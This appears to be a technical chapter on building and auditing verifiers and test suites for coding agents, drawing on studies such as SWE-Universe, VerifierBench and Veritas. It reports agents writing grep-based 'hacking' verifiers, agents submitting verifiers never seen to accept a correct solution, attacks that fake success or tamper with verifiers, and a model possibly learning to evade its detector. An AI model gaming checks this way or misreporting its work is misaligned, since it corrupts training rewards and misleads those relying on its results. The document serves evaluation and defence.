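Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same shortcut in *SWE-Universe* when they had agents write verifiers for real software projects. They turned pull requests (proposed changes to a project on GitHub) into 807,693 tasks for training coding agents. Each task needs a working software environment and a script, `evaluation.sh`, that decides whether an agent's code is right.

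A language model first separates the test changes in a pull request from the fix, and the system discards pull requests without tests. A building agent then receives the repository with the new tests but without the fix. It installs the project's dependencies and writes the script. It can run the tests from the pull request or, if they are hard to start, write its own. Two tools let it switch the repository between the versions before and after the fix.

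When the agent submits a script, the system runs it on both versions. The script must return a non-zero exit code before the fix and zero after it. If it doesn't, the agent gets the result and tries again, up to a limit such as 100 turns. On a set of pull requests held back for testing, this loop raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%.

Chen and colleagues found three types of script among those that agents wrote:

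- **Running developers' tests.** For a login bug in a JavaScript project, the script ran the project's existing tests and looked for particular error patterns in their output.
- **Running tests written by the model.** For a bug in glyphsLib, a Python library for font files, the script set up mock objects, ran the faulty part of the code and checked that it raised no exception.
- **Searching the source code.** For a bug in a Scala project, the script used `grep`, a command that searches text, to look for code structures that it expected the fix to contain.

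The researchers accept scripts that run the code and reject those that only search it, a practice they call "hacking". They note that a patch can contain the expected code and still have logic errors.

Their criterion is whether the script runs the code, which doesn't guarantee a strong check. A program can run without an exception and still return the wrong result, and the glyphsLib script as described would not detect that. The Elvish test would also meet this criterion.

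#### Why checking before and after the fix doesn't help

Suppose an old version of `load_settings` ignored `env`, and the developers fixed it by adding the line `result.update(env)`. This single command is then a complete `evaluation.sh`:

```bash
grep -q "result.update(env)" config.py
```

`grep` returns 1 if it finds no match and 0 if it finds one. The line is absent before the fix and present afterwards, so the script returns 1 and then 0, as the check requires. Any text that the fix adds and the old file lacks gives the same result, whatever the text means, so the check can't distinguish a text search from a test of behaviour.

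The script can misjudge a third program. It accepts one that puts `result.update(env)` after the line that applies the overrides, which gives `env` the wrong precedence, or after `return`, where it never runs. It also rejects a program that correctly uses the equivalent `result |= env`.

How often each error occurs depends on the pattern. An agent that hasn't seen the developers' fix will seldom write the same line, so a long, specific pattern mostly rejects correct work. A short pattern such as `env` mostly accepts wrong work. Either way, the verdict is a poor measure of the program's behaviour, and training uses it as the reward.

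Other simple checks miss the problem for the same reason. In *Veritas*, a verifier is rewritten if it accepts the task's state before any agent has worked on it. A verifier that searches for new text passes this check because the text isn't there yet. Yin and colleagues point out more generally that correctly rejecting an invalid patch doesn't justify every condition in a verifier, since the patch may fail for more than one reason.

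#### How often models took the shortcut

Chen and colleagues compared nine models on 320 pull requests, 40 from each of eight language groups. They report two success rates. One counts every script that distinguishes the two versions of the repository. The other leaves out those that a detector, itself a language model, flags as hacking. The gap is the difference between them in percentage points, calculated here from the unrounded rates. The last column gives flagged scripts as a share of those that distinguished the two versions:

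| Model | Flagged scripts counted | Flagged scripts left out | Gap | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.6% | 75.6% | 10.0 | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 77.8% | 7.2 | 8.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 61.9% | 54.7% | 7.2 | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 55.6% | 48.8% | 6.9 | 12.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 64.1% | 58.4% | 5.6 | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 59.4% | 54.1% | 5.3 | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.6% | 66.9% | 4.7 | 6.6% |
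| Qwen-Next-80A3 | 82.5% | 78.4% | 4.1 | 4.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5% | 69.7% | 2.8 | 3.9% |

If the flagged scripts count, Claude Sonnet 4 ranks first and Qwen-Next-80A3, the model the researchers trained for this job, ranks third. Without those scripts, the two swap places.

Claude Sonnet 4's gap of 10.0 points means that for 32 of the 320 pull requests, the detector flagged a script that had passed the check on both versions. A model that rarely produces a working script has fewer chances to be flagged, and the last column accounts for this. Qwen3-Coder-480B did worst on that measure, although its gap is only the fourth largest. Across all nine models, the detector flagged about one in twelve of the scripts that passed the check.

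These figures don't show how many wrong verdicts the scripts would give, because nobody ran the scripts on other agents' patches. They also leave out scripts that run the code and then make a trivial check. The figures depend on the accuracy of the detector, which Chen and colleagues don't report. The 78.72% they do report is for a separate agent that judges the overall quality of a task.

Qwen-Next-80A3 may have a small gap because it learned to avoid what the detector recognises, which isn't necessarily the same as writing better tests. Its training data included only successful builds without hacking, and the same model powers the detector in the researchers' pipeline. Gemini 3 Pro had a smaller gap without that training, but completed fewer builds. All nine models are old by late 2026 standards, so the table is better evidence that the shortcut exists than of how often current models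 use it.

The researchers collected about 33.3 million pull requests and filtered them down to about a million candidates. Without the detector, about 40,000 of those candidates would have ended up with a script of this kind at Qwen-Next-80A3's rate of 4.1%.

### Preventing and finding keyword-level tests

The easiest remedy is to forbid these tests in the prompt. Han and colleagues do this in their list of prohibited patterns, with the example of an assertion that searches source code for a keyword. A model can avoid that pattern and still write the Elvish test. The list also forbids overly permissive checks, which should cover the Elvish test, but only if the model classifies its own assertion as permissive. A ban is worth including because it takes almost no effort, but it doesn't replace inspecting the tests.

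#### Having a model inspect the tests

The detector in *SWE-Universe* checks each `evaluation.sh` while the building agent is still working. If it flags the script, the attempt fails immediately and the agent has to try another approach, which gives it a chance to write a proper test. A filter at the end of the process would only discard the task. Checking during the build requires another model call for each attempt.

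The detector looks for patterns such as `grep` on source files. Inspecting a pytest suite requires a broader check, because a test can run the code and still check only for a word. In *CodeMidas* (2026), a method for generating coding tasks from existing code, an agent reviews each assertion for restrictions that the task statement doesn't support, such as exact wording, an incidental order or the program's internal structure. The agent replaces these with behavioural checks and runs the revised tests on the reference solution again. If an assertion depends on a private name in the code and no behavioural check can replace it, the method rejects the whole task.

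This review removes checks that are too strict. To find checks that are too lenient, the inspector should also have to describe a wrong program that would pass each test. For the Elvish test, the inspector could easily describe a program that prints the Zsh script. Asking for a concrete program makes it harder to reply with vague approval than asking "is this test strong enough?", and a person can check the answer by running the program.

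#### Scanning the syntax

A short program can find many tests that read the candidate's files. Python's `ast` module turns code into a tree of its parts, so the scan ignores comments and doesn't depend on spacing:

```python
import ast
import sys
from pathlib import Path

SUSPECTS = {"open", "read_text", "getsource", "exists", "is_file"}

tree = ast.parse(Path(sys.argv[1]).read_text())
for node in ast.walk(tree):
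    if isinstance(node, ast.Call):
        name = getattr(node.func, "id", getattr(node.func, "attr", None))
        if name in SUSPECTS:
            print(node.lineno, ast.unparse(node))
```

On the original keyword suite for `load_settings`, it prints two lines:

```text
4 Path('config.py').read_text()
8 Path('config.py').exists()
```

Line 4 is in the helper function `source`, so a reader has to look up where `source` is called to find the four tests that use it. The scan prints nothing for the nine behavioural tests, which write files but never read them.

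The scan also raises false alarms. It flags the earlier test of `services.json`, which opens and parses that file because the agent had to produce it. Flagging only tests that read `.py` files would remove that alarm but miss tests that search configuration files without parsing them. The scan also misses tests that run `grep` as a separate program, unless someone adds a rule for them. It can't find the sixth test, which searches the function's result for "region", because that test reads no files. The scan's output is a list of tests to inspect, and a suite shouldn't fail automatically because the scan flagged one of its tests.

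#### Keeping the words and removing the behaviour

To find tests that check source text instead of behaviour, someone with a working implementation can insert `return None` as the first line of every function and leave the rest in place. The file still contains all its original words, but none of the function bodies run. Any test that still passes deserves a close look.

With this change to the correct version of `load_settings`, all five original keyword tests still pass, but all nine behavioural tests fail. This is a crude form of mutation testing that takes only a few minutes. Unlike the check before and after a fix, it runs the suite on a program that contains the right text but behaves incorrectly.

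The trick doesn't expose tests that search output, because an emptied function has no output to search. For those, the useful change is to keep the output's words and destroy their meaning. Take the correct output, shuffle its words and give the result to the assertion:

```python
import random

def shuffled(text):
    words = text.split()
    random.Random(0).shuffle(words)
    return " ".join(words)
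```

No shell could use a shuffled Elvish script, but a check like Opus 5's would accept it because it is still long and still mentions the commands. A test that loads the script in Elvish would reject it. Some good assertions also pass when the output is shuffled, such as one that looks for a file path in an error message, so a person still has to decide whether the word is all that matters.

#### Keeping source code out of reach

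Another approach is to withhold the source code from the tests. In *TestSuiteBench*, the generated suites can run a compiled program but don't receive its source, so a test can't search the code for `FileNotFoundError`. Python projects normally include their source, so a team would have to run the candidate in a separate container and let the tests reach it through a command line or a network connection. That rules out tests that import a function directly, which makes the approach impractical for many tasks. It also doesn't prevent weak checks of output, since the Elvish case came from this benchmark.

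### When a text check is right

When a criterion is about text, checking the text is a behavioural test. The test author can tell by looking for words in the criterion that specify the text. If neither the criterion nor an outside standard specifies it, the assertion has no basis.

**Messages.** The missing-file test for `load_settings` searches the error message only for the path, because the criterion doesn't specify any other wording. If a criterion gives a complete sentence, the test can compare all of it. pytest's `match` argument treats its text as a regular expression, a pattern in which some characters have special meanings. In `match="absent.json"`, the dot matches any character, so a message about `absent-json` would pass. Applying `re.escape` to the text makes those characters match literally.

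*CodeMidas* applies the same distinction to errors in general. Its tests enforce an exception's type if the task requires it, but accept any wording if the task doesn't specify the message.

A test may require files to be in a location that the task states, such as the `ci/` folder for the four workflow files. It is reasonable to check first that the files exist, and a separate test for this reports a missing file more clearly than a parsing error would. The suite still has to check what the files contain.

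A text search works well when a criterion forbids certain text from appearing. For example, if a program must never write passwords to its log, a test can run it with a password such as `blue-falcon-7781` and search the log for that string. Parsing the log would not improve the test, because the password is harmful wherever it appears there. The test should also check that the log contains the expected entries, since a program that writes no log would otherwise pass.

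Some tasks ask for a document, such as a changelog with a heading for version 2.1.0. The test then has to read the text, because the text is what the agent was asked to produce. It should look for a heading line with "2.1.0" in it, since the number could also appear elsewhere in the file, for example in a sentence about a planned release.

**Libraries.** A company may forbid a library for licensing reasons or require one that its other programs use. Such a criterion concerns the source code, and running the program may not settle it. But searching for the library's name is still a poor test, because the name may appear in a comment. This version reads the import statements instead:

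```python
import ast
from pathlib import Path

def imports(path):
    found = set()
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(Path(path).read_text())):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            found.update(name.name.split(".")[0] for name in node.names)
        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom) and node.level == 0:
            found.add(node.module.split(".")[0])
    return found

def test_does_not_import_requests():
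    """Criterion 5: config.py does not import requests."""
    assert "requests" not in imports("config.py")
```

The test accepts a comment that says "we no longer need requests" and rejects `from requests import get`. It misses a program that builds the library's name at runtime or imports the library through another of its own files. For a project with several files, the test has to inspect all of them.

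A required library is harder to test for than a forbidden one, because a candidate that imports the library but never uses it would still pass a test for the import. If the criterion requires the program to send its requests through a particular library, the test should replace the library's function with a mock and check that the program calls it.

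## Tests that reject correct solutions

A test can run the program, compare exact results and still be wrong, because it may demand something the criteria leave open. This test of `load_settings` replaces Python's `json.load` with a mock and checks that the candidate called it:

```python
from unittest.mock import patch

def test_reads_settings_file(tmp_path):
    """Criterion 1: settings can come from the file."""
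    path = write_file(tmp_path, {"region": "file"})
    with patch("json.load", return_value={"region": "file"}) as load:
        load_settings(path, {}, {})
    load.assert_called_once()
```

A candidate that reads the file as text and passes it to `json.loads` returns the same settings but fails. The earlier `to_seconds` suite had the same kind of flaw because it required the words "empty input".

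Professional developers also write tests that reject correct solutions. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) reports the first three cases below, found in SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers approved in 2024. The fourth comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

| What the test fixes | Requirement in the test | Correct work that fails |
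|---|---|---|
| Location | pylint, a code checker, keeps its data in the system's cache folder | Using `~/.local/share/pylint`, the folder the issue asks for |
| Value | A date field in Django, a web framework, returns "0-0-0" if the year is too large to process | Returning the submitted values, as the field does for other invalid dates |
| Representation | A Django form field stores its maximum length as the number 255 | Storing the text "255", which produces the same web page |
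| Internal structure | pylint has a function called `get_annotation` | Doing the same work in a function with another name |

None of the 30 best public submissions solved the first of these tasks.

### How often models write such verifiers

Yin and colleagues measured the problem with their benchmark, VerifierBench. It has 222 tasks from six existing agent benchmarks, which remained after an audit of those benchmarks' own verifiers. For each task, an agent received the instructions and environment that a solver would get, and wrote a verifier. The researchers then ran the verifier on hidden solutions, 4,993 in all:

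| Solutions | Number | Correct verdict | How the researchers made them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 222 | Pass | Took one for each task |
| Cosmetic variants | 840 | Pass | Changed formatting or other irrelevant details |
| Alternative solutions | 504 | Pass | Used another implementation or sequence of steps |
| Ordinary errors | 2,629 | Fail | Left work unfinished, removed a part, altered an important value or added a new fault |
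| Attacks | 798 | Fail | Mostly exploited a missing check, faked a sign of success or interfered with the verifier |

As in the `to_seconds` example, the score is TPR + TNR − 100, where TPR is the true positive rate and TNR is the true negative rate. Every task counts equally. Crashes and missing verdicts add nothing to either rate, so a score can fall below 0.

All 19 models were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones. Their true positive rates ranged from 21.1% to 70.2%, and their true negative rates from 79.2% to 96.3%. GPT-6-astra had the highest score, 62.1, with rates of 67.4% and 94.6%. Crashes explain only part of the gap, because every model's tests explicitly rejected most of the correct solutions that didn't pass.

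The averages for the 19 models depend heavily on the kind of task:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Mean TPR | Mean TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling the right tools | 95 | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| Changing the state of an environment, such as a shop's database | 80 | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| Changing code | 47 | 40.2% | 90.6% |

The code tasks bear most directly on pytest suites. They come from SWE-bench Verified, and the verifier receives a patch and a copy of the repository in which it can run tests. Results on these tasks varied enormously between models:

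| Model | TPR on code tasks | TNR on code tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 79.5% | 97.5% | 76.9 |
| GPT-6-astra | 78.3% | 97.5% | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 93.2% | 66.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.4% | 95.6% | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 54.5% | 95.6% | 50.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0% | 93.6% | −6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.3% | 69.9% | −25.9 |

Older models lower the 40.2% average, so it understates how well recent models do. But even the two best models failed to accept about one correct patch in five, and these patches may have been easy to accept. In one Django task the researchers describe, the four correct patches were a reference fix and superficial variants of it. A strict verifier is more likely to reject a fix that another agent designs from scratch, because such a fix can differ more from the reference.

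Resistance to cheating was a poor predictor of quality. On the code tasks, the verifiers from 17 models accepted none of the attacks, but those models' scores ranged from −25.9 to 76.9.

### Verifiers that reject everything

In the records of nine models, Yin and colleagues found that 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task, correct or not.

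GPT-6-astra also wrote verifiers for all 222 tasks under four settings, which combined two harnesses with low and high reasoning effort. In each setting, between 68 and 75 of the verifiers rejected every solution, correct or wrong. In the setting with 75, the verifiers overall accepted 64.0% of correct solutions and rejected 95.0% of wrong ones. These rates imply that on the other 147 tasks, the verifiers accepted about 97% of correct solutions and rejected about 92% of wrong ones.

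Verifiers that reject every solution inflate the average true negative rates above, but they are easy to detect by running them on one solution known to be correct. The benchmark probably makes false rejections look more concentrated than they would be in practice, because when the correct solutions to a task all edit the same file, one bad rule about that file rejects them all.

### Three checks that no task required

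Yin and colleagues read the code of selected GPT-6-astra verifiers to find out why the verifiers rejected correct solutions. They attributed a rejection to a check only if the task permitted what the check forbade. They found 16 verifiers with such a check, on 12 tasks. Because they chose verifiers that had failed, the cases can't show how common each mistake is.

**Django.** The task was to correct faulty references in nested database queries. One verifier rejected any patch that changed a file with one of these names:

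```python
("conftest.py", "sitecustomize.py", "__init__.py")
```

The rule makes some sense for the first two, since an agent could use them to interfere with the tests. But `__init__.py` is a standard file in Python packages, and Django keeps ordinary code in some of them. All four correct patches edited `django/db/models/fields/__init__.py`, and the verifier rejected them before running anything. In another harness, the same model wrote a verifier without the file rule, which checked that the test files were unchanged and then tested the queries. It accepted all four correct patches and rejected all ten wrong ones.

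**Matplotlib.** Two verifiers for a task in this plotting library restricted which folders a patch could change. One had a list of permitted folders that omitted `lib/mpl_toolkits/`. The other prohibited changes to any Python file under `lib` outside `lib/matplotlib/`. Both rejected all four correct patches because those patches changed the code for three-dimensional plots, which is in `lib/mpl_toolkits/`.

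In a simulated customer-service task, a customer wanted to remove three office items from an order. The verifier identified the order by counting its office items, using a keyword list that included "laptop", "keyboard", "chair" and "headset" but not "headphones". The order contained a keyboard, headphones and an office chair, so the verifier counted two items instead of three and rejected all nine correct solutions.

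### Why the agents' own trials missed the mistakes

The agents could test their verifiers on solutions they wrote themselves. For the Django task, the agent's trial patch edited `query.py`, which its rule allowed. After the agent fixed several technical problems, the correct patch passed and the incorrect one failed, so the verifier looked finished. The trial patches for Matplotlib likewise changed only files in permitted folders. For 8 of the 16 verifiers, the agents tried only solutions that the faulty check already allowed. More trials of the same kind would not have helped, because the agent's assumption shaped both the check and the solutions it tried.

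For the other eight verifiers, including the one for the shop order, the agent never saw a correct solution pass. Each agent said so in its final message and submitted the verifier anyway. These eight verifiers rejected all 72 correct solutions they judged.

Agents had 20 environment runs per task for both exploring the environment and testing the verifier. With high reasoning effort in the Claude Code harness, they exceeded this limit on 98 of the 127 tasks that allowed such runs. In the customer-service benchmark, they exceeded it on 20 of 32 tasks before writing any verifier. The limit left mistakes undiscovered, but it did not itself cause the rejections, because the final evaluation had a separate allowance. Yin and colleagues recommend reserving some runs for the finished verifier. An agent that has never seen a correct solution pass should report the suite as unfinished.

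More reasoning did not reliably fix the problem. High effort raised GPT-6-astra's scores on code tasks by 3.8 points in one harness and 1.4 in the other, but lowered its scores on state tasks by 5.4 and 3.6.

### Tests written by people

OpenAI's 2024 review of SWE-bench flagged 61.1% of the tasks for possibly unfair tests and discarded 68.3% for various reasons. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the review removed some impossible tasks, not just hard ones.

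SWE-bench Verified still has some tests that reject correct solutions. For a February 2026 audit, OpenAI selected the 138 of its 500 tasks that the o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of the implementation, and in another 18.8% they tested features that the description never mentioned. For example, one task in sympy, a mathematics library, describes a single fault in a function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three faults.

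Models can also pass such tests by recalling details from their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a Django parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 27.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks broken, and human reviewers judged 34.1% broken. Over-strict tests were one of four main causes, along with missing requirements, misleading instructions and tests that checked too little.

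Aggarwal and Hu looked only for over-strict tests, at much lower cost. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's description and tests, but not the developers' fix, and rated how far the tests went beyond the description. The researchers flagged a task only if both models found that the tests would reject some reasonable correct fix. The method flagged 89% of 112 tasks in which human reviewers had already found over-strict tests, and wrongly flagged 4% of 94 tasks that looked sound. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro.

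They then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new fix. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Counting those patches as successes would add between 33 and 60 solved tasks to each of the top 30 submissions. These are upper limits, since a patch may be wrong in the part that the looser test no longer checks.

The same benchmark also has tests that are too lenient. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used GPT-5 to write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the 11,041 patches from leading agents that had passed the original tests. But GPT-5 had access to the developers' fix, and its tests copied details of that fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, even though the method included a step for finding and generalising such tests. The researchers had to inspect all 500 tasks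 by hand and correct the 53 before reporting their results. Zhong and colleagues' agents also tended to copy a reference implementation they could see.

*Veritas* reports that benchmarks' official verifiers are more often too lenient than too strict. DeepSWE's hand-written verifiers are meant to accept any working implementation, yet those for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a reference patch with one block of changes missing. The difference from OpenAI's findings probably reflects what each audit examined. OpenAI's February audit started from tasks that a model kept failing, which are bound to include a larger share of over-strict tests. The *Veritas* audit relied heavily on damaged copies of reference solutions, which expose lenient tests much more readily than strict ones.

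### Tracing each condition to the task

The repair begins with a simple rule: for every condition in a test, find the sentence in the task that requires it. Yin and colleagues recommend this for verifiers, and Aggarwal and Hu's instructions to their two models turn it into a procedure that a person or a model can follow:

1. List everything the test demands, including names, values, types, order and messages.
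2. Mark each demand as stated in the task, settled by convention or existing code, or open. Quote the sentence or name the convention.
3. For each open demand, describe a reasonable correct program that would fail.

If such a program exists, the test needs loosening. The *Veritas* principle then sets how far to go: use the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong. Some typical repairs are:

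| Too strict | Looser | Still rejects |
|---|---|---|
| `pytest.raises(ValueError, match="empty input")` | `pytest.raises(ValueError)` | Returning 0 for an empty text |
| `hosts == ["a", "b"]`, when the order is open | `sorted(hosts) == ["a", "b"]` | A missing or repeated host |
| `widget.attrs["maxlength"] == 255` | `'maxlength="255"' in html` | A missing or different limit |
| The candidate called `json.load` | `result["region"] == "file"` | A program that ignores the file |

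In the second row, comparing sets would be looser still, but it would accept a list with the same host twice.

Sometimes the detail matters to the author; for example, another program may need to import `get_annotation` by that name. The right fix is then to add the name to the acceptance criteria and leave the test unchanged, provided agents see the new wording before they start.

Some tests check conditions that the test writer inferred from data instead of the task. In one of the airline tasks that *Veritas* describes, a customer asks to use her full free baggage allowance, but the task doesn't give its size. Claude Code looked through existing bookings in the same fare class, found none with any bags and concluded that the allowance was zero. Its verifier rejected a correct booking with one free bag, because the earlier customers had chosen to bring fewer bags than the airline allowed.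 A test writer who can't find the airline's rule should ask for it or leave the number of bags unchecked.

Yin and colleagues suggest trying two kinds of solution after a repair. One differs in a way the task permits, such as putting the Django fix in `fields/__init__.py` instead of `query.py`, and should pass. The other violates a single requirement and should fail. They have not measured how much this helps.

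### Loosening too far

A looser test lets more patches through whether or not the original was unfair. To measure this, Aggarwal and Hu took 79 tasks whose tests neither model had flagged and instructed Claude Opus 5.5 to loosen one requirement anyway. Of the 417 patches that had failed the original tests, 29% passed the loosened ones. Most of these came from five tasks. The researchers inspected a few patches from each and found that in four of the tasks, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one, so the loosened tests had stopped checking something that mattered. When the model was free to leave the tests alone, it changed none of the 79.

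A justified repair can still make a test too loose. The original pylint test required the cache folder, while the issue asked for `~/.local/share/pylint`. The loosened test accepted almost any absolute path that mentioned pylint, including `/tmp/pylint`. A better repair would probably have accepted only the two folders. The researchers had checked that each loosened test still failed on the unfixed code, passed the developers' fix and accepted the patches that had passed before. A test that accepts `/tmp/pylint` can meet all three conditions because none of them requires the test to reject a plausible wrong solution.

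Reading the rule about sentences too literally causes the same problem. Yu and colleagues describe a Django task that moves a database password into an environment variable, whose value must be text. Twenty-five patches passed the original test but did not convert a password stored as a number. The researchers' summary of the task doesn't mention numeric passwords, so someone applying the rule strictly might delete the test that catches this fault. Aggarwal and Hu avoid that mistake by defining a correct fix as one that covers "closely related inputs" as well as the reported case.

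## Checking the suite before using it

Before a suite judges anyone's work, its author should run it on programs already known to be right or wrong. Five checks find most of the mistakes:

| Run the suite on | Required result | What this catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The untouched repository | The suite fails | Tests that pass whatever happens | Text searches, and tests that accept unfinished work |
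| A known solution | Every test passes | Wrong expected values, tests that crash | Details copied from that solution |
| Valid alternatives | Every test passes | Over-strict tests | Demands that all the alternatives happen to meet |
| Mutants | Each fails at least one test | Lenient tests, missing cases | Faults that nobody planted |
| All of these again, several times | The same verdicts | Unstable tests | Mistakes that repeat |

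The first two checks take minutes and find broken suites. Mutation testing has to come after correct programs pass, because a test that fails on every program also fails on every mutant and so appears to detect them all.

### The untouched repository

In the `load_settings` example, the untouched repository has no `config.py`, so pytest can't import the function, runs no tests and returns exit code 2. The suite fails, as it should, but it would fail in the same way if every assertion were `assert True`. The author learns more by running the suite against the earlier stub that returns an empty dictionary, because the tests can import it and eight of the nine fail because of how it behaves.

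In an existing project, some tests should pass from the start because they protect behaviour that already works. The author should list in advance which tests must fail. If one of those passes, either the behaviour already exists or the test doesn't check it.

This check doesn't work when the right outcome is to change nothing. *Veritas* audited the official verifiers of 146 tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. In 24 of the tasks, the reference solution makes no change to the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. In 23 of those, the verifier checks nothing else. A suite for such a task has to test something the agent must do, such as giving the customer certain information.

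A suite that fails on the untouched repository, as it should, can still pass incorrect solutions. In another 33 of the 146 tasks, the official verifier rejected an agent that did nothing, yet accepted at least one near miss, such as a solution with one step missing or one value slightly off. On average, it rejected only 53% of the near misses for those tasks.

### A known solution

About a third of the verifiers that GPT-6-astra wrote for VerifierBench rejected every solution. Running each verifier on one correct program would have revealed the fault. This check also catches misspelt names, missing packages and wrong expected values.

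When a reference solution fails a test, the test isn't always wrong. *Veritas* ran the reference solutions of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks against the benchmark's own tests. The reference failed in 22 tasks and produced no verdict in 10, and one environment would not build. *Veritas* attributed all of these problems to its own setup and excluded the tasks. Before blaming a test, the suite's author should therefore confirm that the program ran at all.

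Deleting a failing test makes the suite pass, but it may leave a criterion with no test. The docstrings show whether any other test covers the same criterion.

### Valid alternatives

A useful alternative makes several permitted choices differently from the known solution. This version of `load_settings` is correct:

```python
import json
from pathlib import Path

def load_settings(path, env, overrides):
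    from_file = json.loads(Path(path).read_text())
    result = {"timeout": 30, **from_file, **env, **overrides}
    if isinstance(result.get("port"), str):
        result["port"] = int(result["port"])
    return result
```

It adds a default timeout, calls `json.loads` instead of `json.load`, and lets Python raise the error for a missing file. It passes all nine behavioural tests but fails a test that compares the whole result with an expected dictionary, as well as the earlier test that replaced `json.load` with a mock.

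VerifierBench has about six such variants per task. One way to make them is to leave out an argument that has a documented default. A verifier written by Qwen3.7 Plus treated a missing optional argument as empty instead of applying the default. Yin and colleagues found that every correct solution the agent tried supplied that argument, so the mistake never showed up. *Veritas* makes variants by adding something harmless to the reference, such as an extra request that only reads data.

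Versions made by small edits to one solution will share most of its design. A team can get more varied alternatives by having several agents solve the task from the criteria alone, without the tests. Someone then has to decide which solutions meet every criterion.

### Five mutants of `load_settings`

The original suite has a test in which all three sources set `region`. Suppose the test writer had instead compared the sources two at a time, with this function in place of the first two tests:

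```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("low, high", [
    ("file", "env"), ("file", "overrides"), ("env", "overrides")])
def test_higher_source_wins(tmp_path, low, high):
    """Criterion 1: of two sources, the higher one wins."""
    values = {"file": {}, "env": {}, "overrides": {}}
    values[low] = {"region": "low"}
    values[high] = {"region": "high"}
    path = write_file(tmp_path, values["file"])
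    result = load_settings(path, values["env"], values["overrides"])
    assert result["region"] == "high"
```

The suite now has ten tests, and every correct version of the function passes them. Five mutants show how well it catches faults:

| Mutant | What it does wrong | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Environment and file swapped | The file beats `env` | `test_higher_source_wins`, for file and `env` |
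| Conversion dropped | A text port stays text | `test_text_port_becomes_integer`, for all three sources |
| Error swallowed | A missing file counts as an empty one | `test_missing_file_error_contains_path` |
| Shared state | All calls update one dictionary | `test_override_does_not_reach_next_call` |
| Precedence wrong with three sources | `env` beats `overrides` if the file has the setting too | Nothing |

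The suite catches four of the five, a mutation score of 80%. The mutant that survives looks like this:

```python
def load_settings(path, env, overrides):
    with open(path) as file:
        from_file = json.load(file)
    result = {**from_file, **env, **overrides}
    for name in from_file.keys() & env.keys():
        result[name] = env[name]
    if isinstance(result.get("port"), str):
        result["port"] = int(result["port"])
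    return result
```

That loop runs after the overrides are in place, so if all three sources contain a setting, it replaces the override with the value from `env`. A programmer could easily write the loop to make sure that `env` takes precedence over the file, but the line above it already does this.

A setting can appear in any one, any two, or all three of the sources, which makes seven combinations. The ten tests cover the six combinations with one or two sources. Restoring `test_override_beats_env_and_file` from the original suite covers the combination of all three and catches the last mutant, so the eleven tests score 100%. The property-based test from earlier would almost certainly catch that mutant too, because its three sources draw from the same three names.

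A score based on five mutants is a rough guide, since one more mutant could move it by 17 points. The list of survivors is more useful, because each one points to a test the author could add. Checking which test caught each mutant is useful too. If only the port test caught the shared-state mutant, the test for shared state wouldn't be working.

Some survivors are not faulty. For example, the first correct version of `load_settings` still meets every criterion without its check that the file exists. Mechanical edits often produce such survivors. *Veritas* cut or corrupted Terminal-Bench reference solutions in 133 ways, and the official tests accepted 44 of the results. On inspection, 34 of these still met every requirement, so only 10 revealed gaps in the tests.

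### Repeated runs

A test that sometimes fails on a correct program will reject some candidates by chance. Egashira and colleagues run each generated suite three times on the reference program and discard any test whose result changes. Three runs reliably catch only very unstable tests. If a test fails at random with probability p, it passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5%, a test passes all three runs 86% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it fail requires 59 runs.

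The suite needs repeated runs on faulty programs too, especially if a property-based test draws new inputs each time. *Veritas* ran 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks three times with correct, empty and corrupted patches, and excluded two because a verdict changed between runs.

### When no known solution exists

For new software, there is no correct program to run the suite on, but the check on the untouched repository or a stub still works. *Veritas* automates this check and sorts the results into four kinds: the verifier is usable, it crashes, it accepts work known to be wrong, or the result is unclear. If the verifier crashes or accepts wrong work, *Veritas* rewrites it once and keeps the new version only if it passes the same check.

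The team can then have two or three agents write solutions from the criteria, separately from each other and from the test writer. These programs won't be perfect. In TestSuiteBench, programs that agents wrote from detailed specifications passed between 65% and 93% of the reference tests, depending on the model. When a test fails, either side may be wrong, but the pattern suggests where to look:

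| Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The test fails on every solution | A wrong test or an unclear criterion | Find the sentence that requires the result |
| The test fails on one solution | A fault in that solution, or a test that excludes a permitted choice | Compare both with the criterion |
| The test passes on every solution and on the stub | The test is too weak | Describe a wrong program that it should reject |

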